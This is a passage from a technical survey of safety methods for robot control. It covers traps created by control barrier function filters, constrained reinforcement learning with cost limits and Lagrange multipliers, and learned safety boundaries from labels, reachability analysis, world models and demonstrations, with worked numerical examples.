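The first part follows from the barrier condition. Wherever the filter changes the action, the robot moves exactly at the limit the condition allows, so dh/dt = −αh. At a resting point, dh/dt is zero, so h must be zero too. New resting points therefore lie on the boundary, whereas the traps of a repulsive field lie some distance from the obstacle. The second part requires the desired velocity to point into the forbidden region at a right angle to the boundary. For other dynamics, the condition also depends on which directions the controls can act in and how heavily the program penalises changes to each control.

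These points do not depend on which barrier function describes the safe set. At any boundary point, every valid h for the same set has a gradient in the same direction, perpendicular to the boundary. The gradients differ only in length, and a different c compensates for that. The value of α affects how quickly the robot settles onto the boundary but not where it stops. Mestres and colleagues credit this independence to earlier work by the same group, which also shows that the choice of barrier function, within a broad class, does not affect whether a resting point is stable.

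### A round obstacle, worked through

Suppose a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (2, 0) and the goal is at (0, 0), with distances in metres. The desired velocity is −x, so the robot heads straight for the goal at a speed equal to its distance from the goal. At (3, 0), on the side of the obstacle opposite the goal, v_des is (−3, 0) and ∇h is (1, 0). Since h is zero there, Ψ = −3, so the filter adds (3, 0) and the robot stops. At (1, 0), on the side facing the goal, the desired velocity points away from the obstacle, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

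To see what happens beside the resting point, let θ be the robot's angle around the obstacle, measured from (3, 0). On the boundary, the filter removes the inward part of the desired velocity and leaves the part along the boundary, which works out as:

dθ/dt = 2 sin θ

If θ is exactly zero, the robot stays where it is. If θ is slightly positive or negative, its magnitude grows, so the resting point is a saddle. The robot slides around the obstacle to 120°, where it has a clear path to the goal, and then drives straight there. Starting from 1°, the slide takes about 2.6 seconds, and each tenfold reduction in the starting angle adds about 1.2 seconds. The only starting points that lead to (3, 0) are on the horizontal line behind the obstacle. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, simulated the same layout at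 twice the scale with a closely related controller. All but one of their simulated paths reached the goal, and the other stopped directly behind the obstacle.

Other obstacles can produce more resting points. Mestres and colleagues prove that, in the plane, a single bounded obstacle produces 2l − 1 of them, of which l are saddles and l − 1 are stable traps, for some whole number l ≥ 1. They assume that every resting point is either a saddle or stable. The paths leading into the l saddles divide the plane into l regions, each containing exactly one point that attracts the robots within it. One of these points is the goal, so the other l − 1 are traps. The round obstacle is the simplest case, with l = 1. The result agrees with the count for navigation functions, where one obstacle requires as many saddles as hollows if there are no peaks, so a barrier filter is no better than a carefully designed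 potential at removing the last saddle.

If the boundary surrounds the robot instead, the number of resting points is even, possibly zero, and half of them are traps. Mestres and colleagues give an example in an empty round room with a radius of about 3.2, centred at (0, 2), with the goal at (0, 0). Without walls, the desired motion reaches the goal from everywhere, but it takes a wide curve. At (3, 3), on the wall, the desired velocity is (9, 3), which points straight out of the room, so the robot gets stuck there even though the direct line to the goal is clear.

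### When the resting point becomes a trap

Whether a resting point catches many robots depends largely on the shape of the boundary around it. Keep the desired velocity −x, and let R be the distance from the resting point to the goal. Let r be the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary at that point. If the robot moves a small distance s sideways along the boundary, two effects compete. The desired velocity gains a part that returns the robot to the centre line at speed s. But the boundary has also tilted by an angle of s/r, so part of the forward motion, about Rs/r, now carries the robot further sideways. The displacement therefore grows at a rate of:

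R/r − 1

For the round obstacle, this is 3/1 − 1 = 2, as before. A flat wall has infinite r, which gives −1, so the displacement shrinks and the robot settles. In a dent, the boundary tilts the other way, and both effects return the robot to the resting point. Any resting point at the bottom of a dent is therefore stable under this desired velocity, however close the goal is, which is why non-convex obstacles are so likely to trap robots.

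Mestres and colleagues work out such a case for an obstacle with two round lobes joined by a narrower waist. When the goal is on the other side of the waist, the robot stops in the dent on its own side. As long as the waist curves inward, this happens however strongly the robot heads for the goal. For another non-convex obstacle and a vehicle with only one control, they find that every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal has a trap, though a nonlinear controller might avoid it.

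A convex obstacle can also trap a robot. A long, thin ellipse 6 m wide and 1 m thick has a radius of curvature r = 18 m at the middle of its flat side, so a robot behind it gets stuck if the goal is less than 18 m away. Even a round obstacle can trap a robot if the desired motion corrects errors more strongly in one direction than another. Notomista and Saveriano (2021), in *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets*, simulate a robot that corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as forward ones. The goal is at the origin and an obstacle of radius 1 is at (0, 3). The growth rate at the resting point (0, 4) is 4/1 − 6 = −2, so the point is stable, and the sideways correction brings the robot back when it begins to slide around the obstacle.

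Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada had already identified this problem and given a general test for it in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020). They represent the task by a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the robot is from finishing, which the controller is designed to reduce. Roughly, a resting point is stable if the boundary there bends less sharply than the curve on which this measure is constant. In one of their simulations, a robot that started well away from a round obstacle still failed to reach the goal.

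Besides stopping at a resting point, a robot can get stuck in a limit cycle, a closed path that it follows forever. Mestres and colleagues construct an example in three dimensions. The obstacle is a sphere of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0), and the desired motion spirals in toward the origin. A robot on a certain circle on the far side of the sphere keeps going around that circle, and no choice of h or α prevents this. In practice, few robots would end up there, because small displacements along the sphere grow, leading toward the goal on one side of the circle and to a stable trap at (3, 0, 0) on the other. In the plane, a large enough α rules out limit cycles.

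A filtered system can also avoid the forbidden region but move ever further from its goal, without limit. Mestres and colleagues show that every linear system with fewer controls than state variables has some safe set where this happens from certain starting states, whatever the controller. If the forbidden region is bounded, they prevent it by making α large enough for the chosen starting area.

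### Why an accurate boundary is not enough

Whether a point is a resting point depends only on the boundary and the desired motion. A network that learned the boundary perfectly would therefore trap the robot in the same places as a perfect formula, and more training data about what is forbidden could not remove these traps. The robot stops because the planner keeps outputting a direction that the filter must block.

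Small errors in a learned boundary can create new traps. Suppose a network represents the round obstacle correctly except that it flattens a patch 20 cm wide around (3, 0). The boundary moves by at most 5 mm, but r is now infinite on that patch, so the growth rate changes from 2 to −1 and the saddle becomes a trap for robots that arrive there. The flat patch would barely change the average boundary error, and a collision test might miss it entirely.

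### Controllers that avoid some of the traps

The simplest remedy is to change the desired motion. For a round obstacle in the plane and a linear system with full control of its motion, Mestres and colleagues show that a designer can always choose a controller that leaves only one saddle. Designers can't identify a good controller from how fast it approaches the goal, because for any two negative rates of convergence, one controller with those rates leaves a single saddle and another creates a stable trap. Testing the planner without its filter could easily miss the trap.

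Tan and Dimarogonas address a different fault, which arises when the designer adds progress toward the goal to the quadratic program as a soft condition. Minimizing control effort may then slow or stop the robot's progress, creating resting points inside the safe set, away from any obstacle. In one example, the robot can settle √(2/p) from the goal, where p is the penalty on missing the progress condition, so with p = 2 it can stop 1 m short. Their version starts with a controller that already reaches the goal and uses the program to change it only as needed. They prove that this removes every resting point inside the safe set except the goal. The point behind the round obstacle remains, which they attribute to the same limit on smooth rules that applies to navigation functions.

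Reis and colleagues' controller changes the direction of the pull while the robot is moving by rotating the Lyapunov function around the goal. Near the obstacle, an extra condition stops the pull from lining up with the boundary's normal. They prove that this leaves no resting points on the boundary of a single convex obstacle, and all their simulated paths reached the goal. The method needs an uneven pull, since rotating an even one changes nothing. Tan and Dimarogonas point out that Reis and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the enlarged program always has a solution.

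Notomista and Saveriano handle several non-convex obstacles by mapping the robot's surroundings to an imaginary space in which every obstacle is a ball. The program moves and shrinks the balls there to keep them away from the robot, then converts the resulting motion back to the real space. They prove that deadlocks remain only for a set of configurations with zero area or volume. In simulation, a three-jointed arm reached its goal past two obstacles, and a real wheeled robot did the same in a small arena. With a standard barrier filter, both robots got stuck.

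The method has a drawback similar to that of navigation functions, because it needs the map between the two spaces. Notomista and Saveriano use Rimon and Koditschek's formula for star-shaped obstacles, whose whole boundary is visible from some point inside. For other shapes, they suggest computing the map numerically. A boundary that exists only as the output of a trained network has no such formula, so someone would have to extract its shape before using this method.

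## Training an agent with penalties and cost limits

The methods described so far require someone to supply the obstacle's position or a barrier function. Reinforcement learning can work without either. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase its total reward. To teach avoidance, the designer reduces the reward whenever the agent enters the forbidden region. The training environment must detect the entry, but the agent never receives a map of the region.

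### A penalty in the reward

The penalty arrives only on contact, so the agent has to learn to recognise danger earlier. Many methods train a value function, V, which estimates the total reward the agent will collect from a given state onward. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, training moves V(s) toward:

r + γV(s′)

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first crash lowers the value estimate only for the state just before it. When the agent next passes through an earlier state on the same path, that state's estimate falls too. Over many runs, the penalty spreads back along the paths that led to crashes.

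The car in the earlier example approaches a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Suppose a crash gives a reward of −50, there are no other rewards, each step lasts 0.1 seconds and γ is 0.99. From 8 m away with the brakes fully on, the car hits the wall during the twelfth step, so the correct value is −50 × 0.99¹¹, or about −45. From 12 m it stops in time, so the value is 0. An accurate value function therefore accounts for braking distance, unlike a repulsive field based on distance alone.

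However, this value depends on what the agent currently does, not on what it could do, so the value at 12 m is also negative if the agent hasn't yet learned to brake there. The agent also has to crash to learn. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods without a memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

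An agent that has learned the danger correctly may still accept it. Suppose a shortcut saves 10 points, and crossing it leads to contact with probability 0.1. If the penalty for contact is 50, the expected penalty is 5, so crossing gains 5 points on average. If the penalty is 200, the expected penalty is 20 and crossing loses 10 points on average. But if the agent underestimates the probability as 0.04, it expects a penalty of only 8 and crosses. An agent can easily make this mistake after 25 crossings, because one contact suggests a probability of 0.04, and when the true probability is 0.1, 25 crossings produce one contact or none about 27% of the time.

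Like the delivery robot with its closed area, an agent that knows the correct probability still crosses if the gain is large enough. At a cost of 200, it would cross if another job made the shortcut worth 30 points. Ray and colleagues warn that if the designer sets an enormous penalty, the agent may fail to learn anything. They add that no formula gives the right penalty for a safety requirement before training.

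### A limit on average cost

Ray and colleagues propose keeping the two objectives separate. The agent receives a reward r for progress and a cost c for unsafe events, and the designer sets a cost limit d. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

Each sum runs over one episode, a single attempt of fixed length, and E is the average over many episodes. The designer now chooses how much violation to allow instead of choosing a penalty.

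Any limit above zero permits some violations, and the best policy often uses the whole allowance. Suppose each contact on the shortcut has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.02 contacts per trip. If crossing the shortcut causes 0.1 contacts on average, the best permitted policy crosses on one trip in five. An agent following this policy meets its limit exactly and hits something about once every 50 trips. Better training won't make it safer, because crossing less often would reduce its reward.

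The usual limit is much looser. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks released by Ray and colleagues, robots must reach goals past fragile objects, moving obstacles and marked danger areas. An unsafe step normally has a cost of 1. The benchmark doesn't fix a limit, but Ray and colleagues used 25 per 1,000-step episode in all their constrained experiments. Others have kept that limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, counts a policy as safe if its average episode cost is below 25.

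An agent can meet this limit with 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or with 39 clean episodes and one in which all 1,000 steps are unsafe. *SteinGate* (2026) criticises average limits because they let many safe runs offset a rare catastrophe. Measured costs can be very uneven. In one wheeled-robot test, *Saute RL* (2022) reports an average cost of 13.7 for a widely used method, but one episode in ten had a cost of at least 48 and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 83.

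### Why the price of a violation oscillates

To solve the constrained problem, most methods turn the cost back into a penalty and adjust its size during training. They maximise reward minus λ times cost, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as the price of a violation. After each round of training, they update it:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J − d))

Here J is the agent's measured average cost, and K sets how quickly the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while J is above the cost limit and falls while J is below it.

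The shortcut example shows why the penalty weight λ overshoots. With a cost limit of 0.02, the correct λ is 100, where crossing neither gains nor loses points, and the agent should cross on 20% of trips. Suppose training changes that share at a speed proportional to the net gain from crossing, which is 10 − 0.1λ. If λ starts at 100 and the agent crosses on 30% of trips, the cost is above the limit, so λ rises and the share starts to fall. When the share reaches 20%, the cost equals the limit, but λ is at its highest because it has been rising the whole time. Crossing still loses points, so the share keeps falling to 10%. By then λ is back at 100, and it continues to fall until the share has climbed back to 20%. In this simplified model the cycle never ends, and the cost swings between 0.01 and 0.03.

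Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found this pattern in real training runs, with cost and multiplier a quarter of a cycle apart. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues added two terms to make a PID controller, a standard device in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

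- Δ is the current excess, J − d. It raises the price as soon as the cost is too high and removes that increase as the cost comes down.
- I is the running sum of past excesses, kept at zero or above. It does the work of the ordinary update.
- ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. It can raise the price before the agent reaches the limit.

In the simplified model, adding the Δ term makes the swings die out. Stooke and colleagues saw a similar result with a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons. Under the ordinary update, the robot's cost oscillated at cost limits from 50 to 200. The Δ term damped these oscillations, and the ∂ term removed the overshoot. A larger K_I alone also reduced the oscillations, but the penalty multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

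Later results are less favourable to the PID method. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between it and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states that PID often fails to beat the ordinary update in practice. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a similar controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances during training.

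CARMEL, the wheeled robot that swung from wall to wall in a narrow corridor, also had delayed feedback, but its delay was only a fraction of a second. With a multiplier, the delay lasts for many training updates, and the agent takes risks more often, then less often, as training goes on, though the robot may drive smoothly throughout. This oscillation stops when training ends, but the robot keeps the policy it had at that moment. In the shortcut example, that policy could average 0.01 contacts per trip or 0.03.

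The remedies also differ: Stooke and colleagues reduced the swings by making the multiplier adjust faster, whereas a stronger reaction to the walls makes CARMEL less stable, according to Koren and Borenstein's formula.

Setting d to zero doesn't solve the problem. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) notes that the ordinary multiplier can then only rise, because the cost can never be below the limit. The agent may remain unsafe for a long time if the multiplier starts too low, or stay overcautious if it starts too high.

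### How often trained agents still violate

Wagner and colleagues trained agents with eleven methods and a cost limit of zero, and counted the episodes with no violations. They used seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and ran each method five times for 20 million steps. Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve 75% of the cost reduction available in that step, which leaves room to improve the reward. The table gives some results for Point Goal, in which a simple robot visits a series of goals among many hazards.

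| Method | Episodes with no violation | Average cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 110 | 7.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 42 | 2.8 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 18 | 2.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 17 | 0.1 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 81% | 17 | −2.3 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | 8.7 | −2.5 |

PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms, and the methods labeled "Lagrangian" use a multiplier. CUP and C-TRPO restrict each policy update in other ways. The robot earns reward for moving toward its goals, so a negative score suggests that it mostly moved away from them. The methods with the fewest violations made little or no progress.

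The last four methods in the table have an average cost below 25, so they would count as safe under the customary limit. Yet between 12% and 32% of their episodes contained a violation. Results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for PPO-Lagrangian, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

Results on easier tasks were much better. SB-TRPO had no violations in 98% to 100% of episodes on two tasks that required robots to obey a speed limit. But on Point Goal and its counterpart with a wheeled robot, no method avoided violations in more than 89% of episodes. Wagner and colleagues think rare cost signals and noisy estimates during training are partly responsible, and they recommend adding safeguards when the agent is in use. They also retrained the other methods with a cost limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the agents used the extra allowance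 and became much less safe without earning substantially more reward.

These rates come from the same kinds of randomly generated layouts that the agents trained on, so they don't measure performance in unfamiliar surroundings. In a newer benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues compared seven methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and again no method was best on all of them. Learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

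### Requiring safety at every step

A small enough limit on average cost can still bound the share of episodes that contain a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the costs so that, without discounting, the constraint keeps the expected number of unsafe steps per episode at or below a small number δ. Every episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so the share of such episodes can't exceed δ, or 1% if δ is 0.01. A limit of 25 gives no such bound, because a policy can meet it and still take unsafe steps in every episode.

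A small limit can also reject policies that rarely fail. If one episode in a thousand contains 100 unsafe steps and the rest contain none, the average is 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, which exceeds a limit of 0.01.

Several other papers from 2026 require safety in every state along the path rather than on average. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) does this because a policy can satisfy an average limit while individual runs break the rule. *MDPO* (2026) limits both the total cost and the largest risk along the path, and shows that a strict enough risk limit guarantees that the cost limit is also met.

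Zhang and colleagues give each state its own penalty multiplier because, they argue, a single multiplier makes the agent too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Since there are infinitely many states, a network has to output the multipliers, and this makes the oscillation worse. When the network raises the multiplier at a hazard, it may also raise it in safe places nearby. Once the agent learns to avoid the hazard, new training data no longer includes it, and the network may stop outputting a high multiplier there even though the hazard remains.

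Their remedy adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the Lagrange multiplier is still adjusting. They also train the multiplier network toward a calculated target value instead of adjusting its weights directly by the size of the violation. They report better safety and reward than earlier methods. Their convergence proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly and that the violation is a convex function of the policy, which may not hold for a real robot.

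Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, change the value function so that reward can't offset a violation. They train a separate safety value, which estimates how close the current policy will come to the forbidden region, and use it to cap the ordinary value. An action that leads to contact with the region then gets a low value no matter how much time it saves. In the shortcut example, raising the reward from 10 to 30 points would no longer make crossing worthwhile.

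Rao and colleagues tested this on eleven simulated tasks while an adversary disturbed the robot. Their method's average cost was at most 0.03 on every task. PPO-Lagrangian, trained with a cost limit of zero, averaged 153 on one task, and the spread across its five training runs suggests that nearly all of that cost came from a single run.

But eight of the eleven tasks impose speed limits, a type of task SB-TRPO also did well on, and the other three involve hopping, walking and balancing. None is an obstacle course like Point Goal. Rao and colleagues prove safety at all times for a finite set of states with exactly computed values, and acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold when neural networks approximate those values.

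## Learning the boundary from labels, simulation or demonstrations

An agent trained with penalties or cost limits represents the forbidden region only implicitly, in its choice of actions, so an engineer can't extract that representation and use it to check a different planner. Other methods train a network that only evaluates whether states are safe, and a filter or planner can use this network whatever the goal is. Four kinds of network are common, and a "safe" output means something different in each.

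| Network | Learns from | What the output means |
|---|---|---|
| Collision classifier | States labelled as collision or no collision | The probability that the robot is in collision now |
| Neural barrier function | Labelled states and steps between states | Positive on a set that the robot should be able to stay inside |
| Reachability value | A measure of failure and real or simulated steps | How close to failure the robot comes if it takes the best possible actions |
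| Inferred constraint | Safe demonstrations and the goal of each one | High in states that demonstrators avoid although their goals would draw them there |

### Classifiers and barriers

A collision classifier computes a score for each state and converts it into a probability p of a collision. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is −log p for a state labelled as a collision and −log(1 − p) for any other state. The loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right.

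*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) describes a robot-arm planner that uses such a classifier. The planner takes steps that reduce the sum of two main terms, one that falls as the hand gets closer to its target and one that rises with the predicted probability of collision. The second term is in effect a learned repulsive field, added to the goal's attraction as in the original method.

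The learned push has an unusual shape, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose a robot moves along a line, d is its distance in metres from an obstacle's surface, and the classifier has learned p = 1/(1 + e^(10d)). We can compare this with the barrier function h = 10d.

| Distance from the surface | Collision probability | Slope of the probability, per metre | Slope of the barrier, per metre |
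|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 m | 0.007 | 0.07 | 10 |
| 1 m | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 10 |
| 2 m | 0.000000002 | 0.00000002 | 10 |

At 2 m the classifier correctly predicts no collision, but its slope barely indicates which direction is safer. The score inside the classifier, −10d, is just as steep as the barrier, but converting it to a probability flattens it. The arm planner softens the effect by dividing the score by 3 and using −log(1 − p) as its penalty. With the same numbers, that penalty has a slope of about 0.004 at 2 m and more than 3 inside the obstacle, so it still pushes the planner away late and abruptly. Ravula and Ramesh blame this "cliff-edge" shape for trapping the planner, and in their tests a barrier produced more successful plans than the best-tuned classifier.

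Their barrier network has the same layers as the classifier but outputs an unbounded number h. Its loss has three terms:

- max(0, 1 − h(x)) for each state x labelled safe, which is zero once h reaches 1
- max(0, 1 + h(x)) for each state labelled unsafe, which is zero once h falls to −1
- max(0, (1 − α)h(x) − h(x′)) for each step from x to x′, which is zero if h loses at most a share α of its value

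The first two terms set the sign of h. The third applies the barrier condition from the earlier discussion of filters to one step at a time. If h falls from 2 to 1 in a step and α is 0.2, the condition requires h to be at least 1.6 after the step, so the loss for that step is 0.6.

The third term can conflict with the labels. Suppose the car is 8 m from a wall, moving at 10 m/s, and needs 10 m to stop. If the labels mark only contact with the wall as unsafe, this state counts as safe, so h must start at 1 or more. The third term then keeps h positive at every later step, but the car hits the wall, where h must be −1 or less. No function can satisfy all three terms along this path, so labels for a barrier have to mark the backward reachable tube, not just the wall. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*,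 apply the third term only to steps that start and end in states labelled safe. This avoids a direct conflict at the boundary but makes the result depend even more on the labels.

The loss also doesn't guarantee a useful slope. A function that jumps from −1 to 1 at the obstacle's surface and stays flat on both sides makes the first two terms zero. The filter formula given earlier divides by the squared slope of h, so a flat barrier gives it no direction to correct the robot in. Something in the training has to keep the slope from vanishing far from an obstacle.

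### A value that accounts for braking

Reachability methods compute the tube themselves, starting from a margin ℓ(s) that is positive outside the forbidden region and negative inside it. Signed distance is the usual choice. The value V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will meet from state s onward if it takes the best possible actions. The lowest margin occurs either now or later, so V satisfies:

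V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. To apply the equation to the car, suppose the car can pass through the wall. From 8 m, full braking stops it 2 m beyond the surface, so V is −2. From 12 m, it stops 2 m short, so V is +2. These values match the margins from the braking formula, although the equation's only inputs were distances and the car's dynamics. The states with negative V make up the tube's interior.

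Repeatedly applying this equation to a guess doesn't necessarily lead to the right answer, because wrong functions can satisfy it too. If ℓ never falls below −100, for example, a V equal to −100 everywhere is a perfect solution. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version with a discount factor γ below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

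The constant −100 no longer solves the equation unless ℓ is −100 everywhere. Each round of updates now multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses for V by at most γ, so all guesses converge to the same solution. Training works as it does for an ordinary value function, with the right-hand side of this equation as the target, but V represents the worst margin instead of a sum of rewards.

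The discount also moves the boundary. Suppose the car's computer acts every 0.1 seconds. At 10 m/s, the true boundary is 10 m from the wall. Solving the discounted equation for this car puts the boundary at 9.3 m with γ = 0.99 and at 5.2 m with γ = 0.9. A car 8 m away cannot avoid the wall, but with γ = 0.9 its value is about +2.8, so even a network that learned this equation perfectly would label it safe.

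*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The car hits the wall during the twelfth step, and with γ = 0.9 an episode has only a 28% chance of lasting that long. The discounted value therefore makes the car look safer than it is, because the episode may end before the crash. As γ approaches 1, the boundary returns to its true position, but learning converges more slowly. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different update intended to converge without moving the boundary, and reports close agreement with conventional solutions in numerical experiments.

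Derajić trains networks on solutions that a conventional solver computes in advance, rather than by trial and error. The network takes the robot's current observations and outputs only the correction to signed distance described earlier, which its design prevents from being negative. A badly trained network can therefore get the braking distance wrong, but it can never label a point inside a detected obstacle as safe. For robots with too many state variables for a grid, Derajić replaces the solver with a search over sequences of extreme control settings, such as full left or full braking. This search, combined with a loss based on the reachability equation, produced candidate barriers for systems with up to 13 state variables.

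### Failures that are easier to see than to define

Signed distance doesn't help when the failure is spilling a bag of sweets, because there is no convenient formula for the position of every sweet in a soft bag and no good simulator for how the sweets move when a gripper pulls on the bag. But a person can easily see in a photograph that sweets are on the table. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter from such judgements.

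One method first trains a world model on recordings of a robot's camera images and actions, with an encoder that turns each image into a latent state z. It then trains a network ℓ(z) on the recorded images, labeled as safe or failed, with a loss of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for safe images and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for failed ones. The positive constant δ keeps the network from outputting zero for everything.

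The next stage solves the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, with latent states in place of physical ones and ℓ(z) in place of distance. Reinforcement learning runs inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills during this stage. In the car experiment described below, each simulated run starts from a real recorded image and ends after 25 steps, because longer predictions drift away from the model's training data. Training produces a value network and a safety policy, which chooses actions that keep the value high.

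When the robot is in use, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. The same filter can check actions from a trained policy or from a person steering the robot remotely.

The first test used a simulated car whose safe states could be computed exactly on a grid. The car drove at 1 m/s, could go straight or turn at a fixed rate, and had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The filter received only images and the car's heading, and its world model was trained on 2,000 runs of random driving. On this simple problem, the filter was only slightly less accurate than a reachability network that received the car's true position and the true obstacle. Compared with the grid solution, the filter wrongly labelled 0.3% of states safe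 and 2.1% unsafe, while the network wrongly labelled 1.1% safe and 0.8% unsafe. Out of 250 starting states from which escape was possible, the filter's safety policy kept the car safe from 240 and the network's from 246.

Nakamura and colleagues then left all right turns out of the training data. The filter now labelled states unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape, because the world model had never learned that the car could turn right. The learned tube therefore depends on the actions recorded in the training data as well as on what the robot can do.

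In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over. In one recorded failure, the image classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value network's output turned negative at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip, although nobody had supplied a formula for this point of no return.

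The policy was trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over, but without the filter it still did so in 18 of 50 trials. With the filter, it knocked blocks over in 10 of 50 trials and lifted the green block in the other 40. An alternative filter, which estimated the probability of a future violation, was much more sensitive to its settings. With a risk threshold of 0.1, blocks fell in 14 trials and 34 succeeded. With a threshold of 0.05, blocks fell in 11 trials and only 4 succeeded. Fifty trials are too few to put much weight on the difference between 10 and 14, but the drop from 34 successes to 4 is hard to attribute to chance.

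The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,000 runs of random motion, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained one policy on bad technique, gripping the closed end of the bag. Without the filter, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and 3 of those spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a second policy, trained on good technique, which lost one Skittle in 15 lifts with or without it.

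The filter can only prevent failures that the world model can predict, so somebody has to record examples of the failure first, which is acceptable for spilled sweets but not for injuries to people. The filter also did not prevent spills from two types of M&M bag, which behave differently from the Skittles bags it was trained on. Errors in the world model, the image classifier and the value network can all move the boundary, and the filter has no formal guarantee.

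### When yes-or-no labels make the value flat

A label shows whether a failure has happened, not how close it is, so the margin ℓ can end up as a step function, with one value for every safe image and another for every failure. If ℓ is +1 in front of the car's wall and −1 inside it, the undiscounted value at 10 m/s is +1 at 10.1 m from the wall and −1 at 9.9 m. The boundary is in the right place, but the value stays at +1 until the car crosses it, so it gives no indication that the car is getting closer.

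A filter that switches to the safety policy at the last moment can still use such a value, but one that makes small corrections along the way cannot, because every action looks equally safe until very late. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) prove that if the system's dynamics are not too sensitive to small changes in state, the steepest slope of the value is at most a constant times the steepest slope of the margin. Smoothing the margin therefore limits how abruptly the value can change.

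Training can smooth a network's safety margin without new labels. It draws a straight line in latent space between a safe example and a failed one, picks a point on the line, and penalises the network if the margin's slope there differs from a chosen number. Another part of the loss raises the margin for safe examples and lowers it for failures. In a simulated driving task, this method reduced the largest jump in the margin during a run from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, while the accuracy of the labels stayed about the same.

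They also found a gap in the value network's training data. The network normally trains on actions from the safety policy, which may never pick up the bag, but a filter has to evaluate actions from the task policy, which are rare in that data. They therefore took half of the training episodes from each policy.

The real arm ran a lifting policy with the Skittles bag in 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Every filter tested prevented all spills, but the filters differed in how often the robot finished.

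| Filter | Spilled | Stopped without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Small corrections, without smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Small corrections, with smoothing | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the first two filters, the policy stalled whenever it would otherwise have spilled, and it completed no more lifts overall. Only the filter with small corrections and a smooth margin helped the policy complete lifts it would otherwise have failed. A network can thus classify states accurately and still be of little use to a planner, because planning also requires identifying which nearby action is safer.

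### What careful drivers leave out

A planner can learn the forbidden region from demonstrations by someone who can do the task safely, treating whatever that person seems to avoid as forbidden. This doesn't require anyone to recognise failures, which labelling does.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this idea into a precise rule. Suppose a demonstrator wants the shortest route but takes a detour. Every shorter route that the robot could physically have followed must break some unknown constraint, or the demonstrator would have taken it. Their program generates many of these shorter routes, divides the space into cells, and searches for a map in which every cell on a demonstrated route is allowed and every shorter route contains at least one forbidden cell. If a shorter route crosses cells A, B and C, and other demonstrations pass safely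 through A and C, then B must be forbidden.

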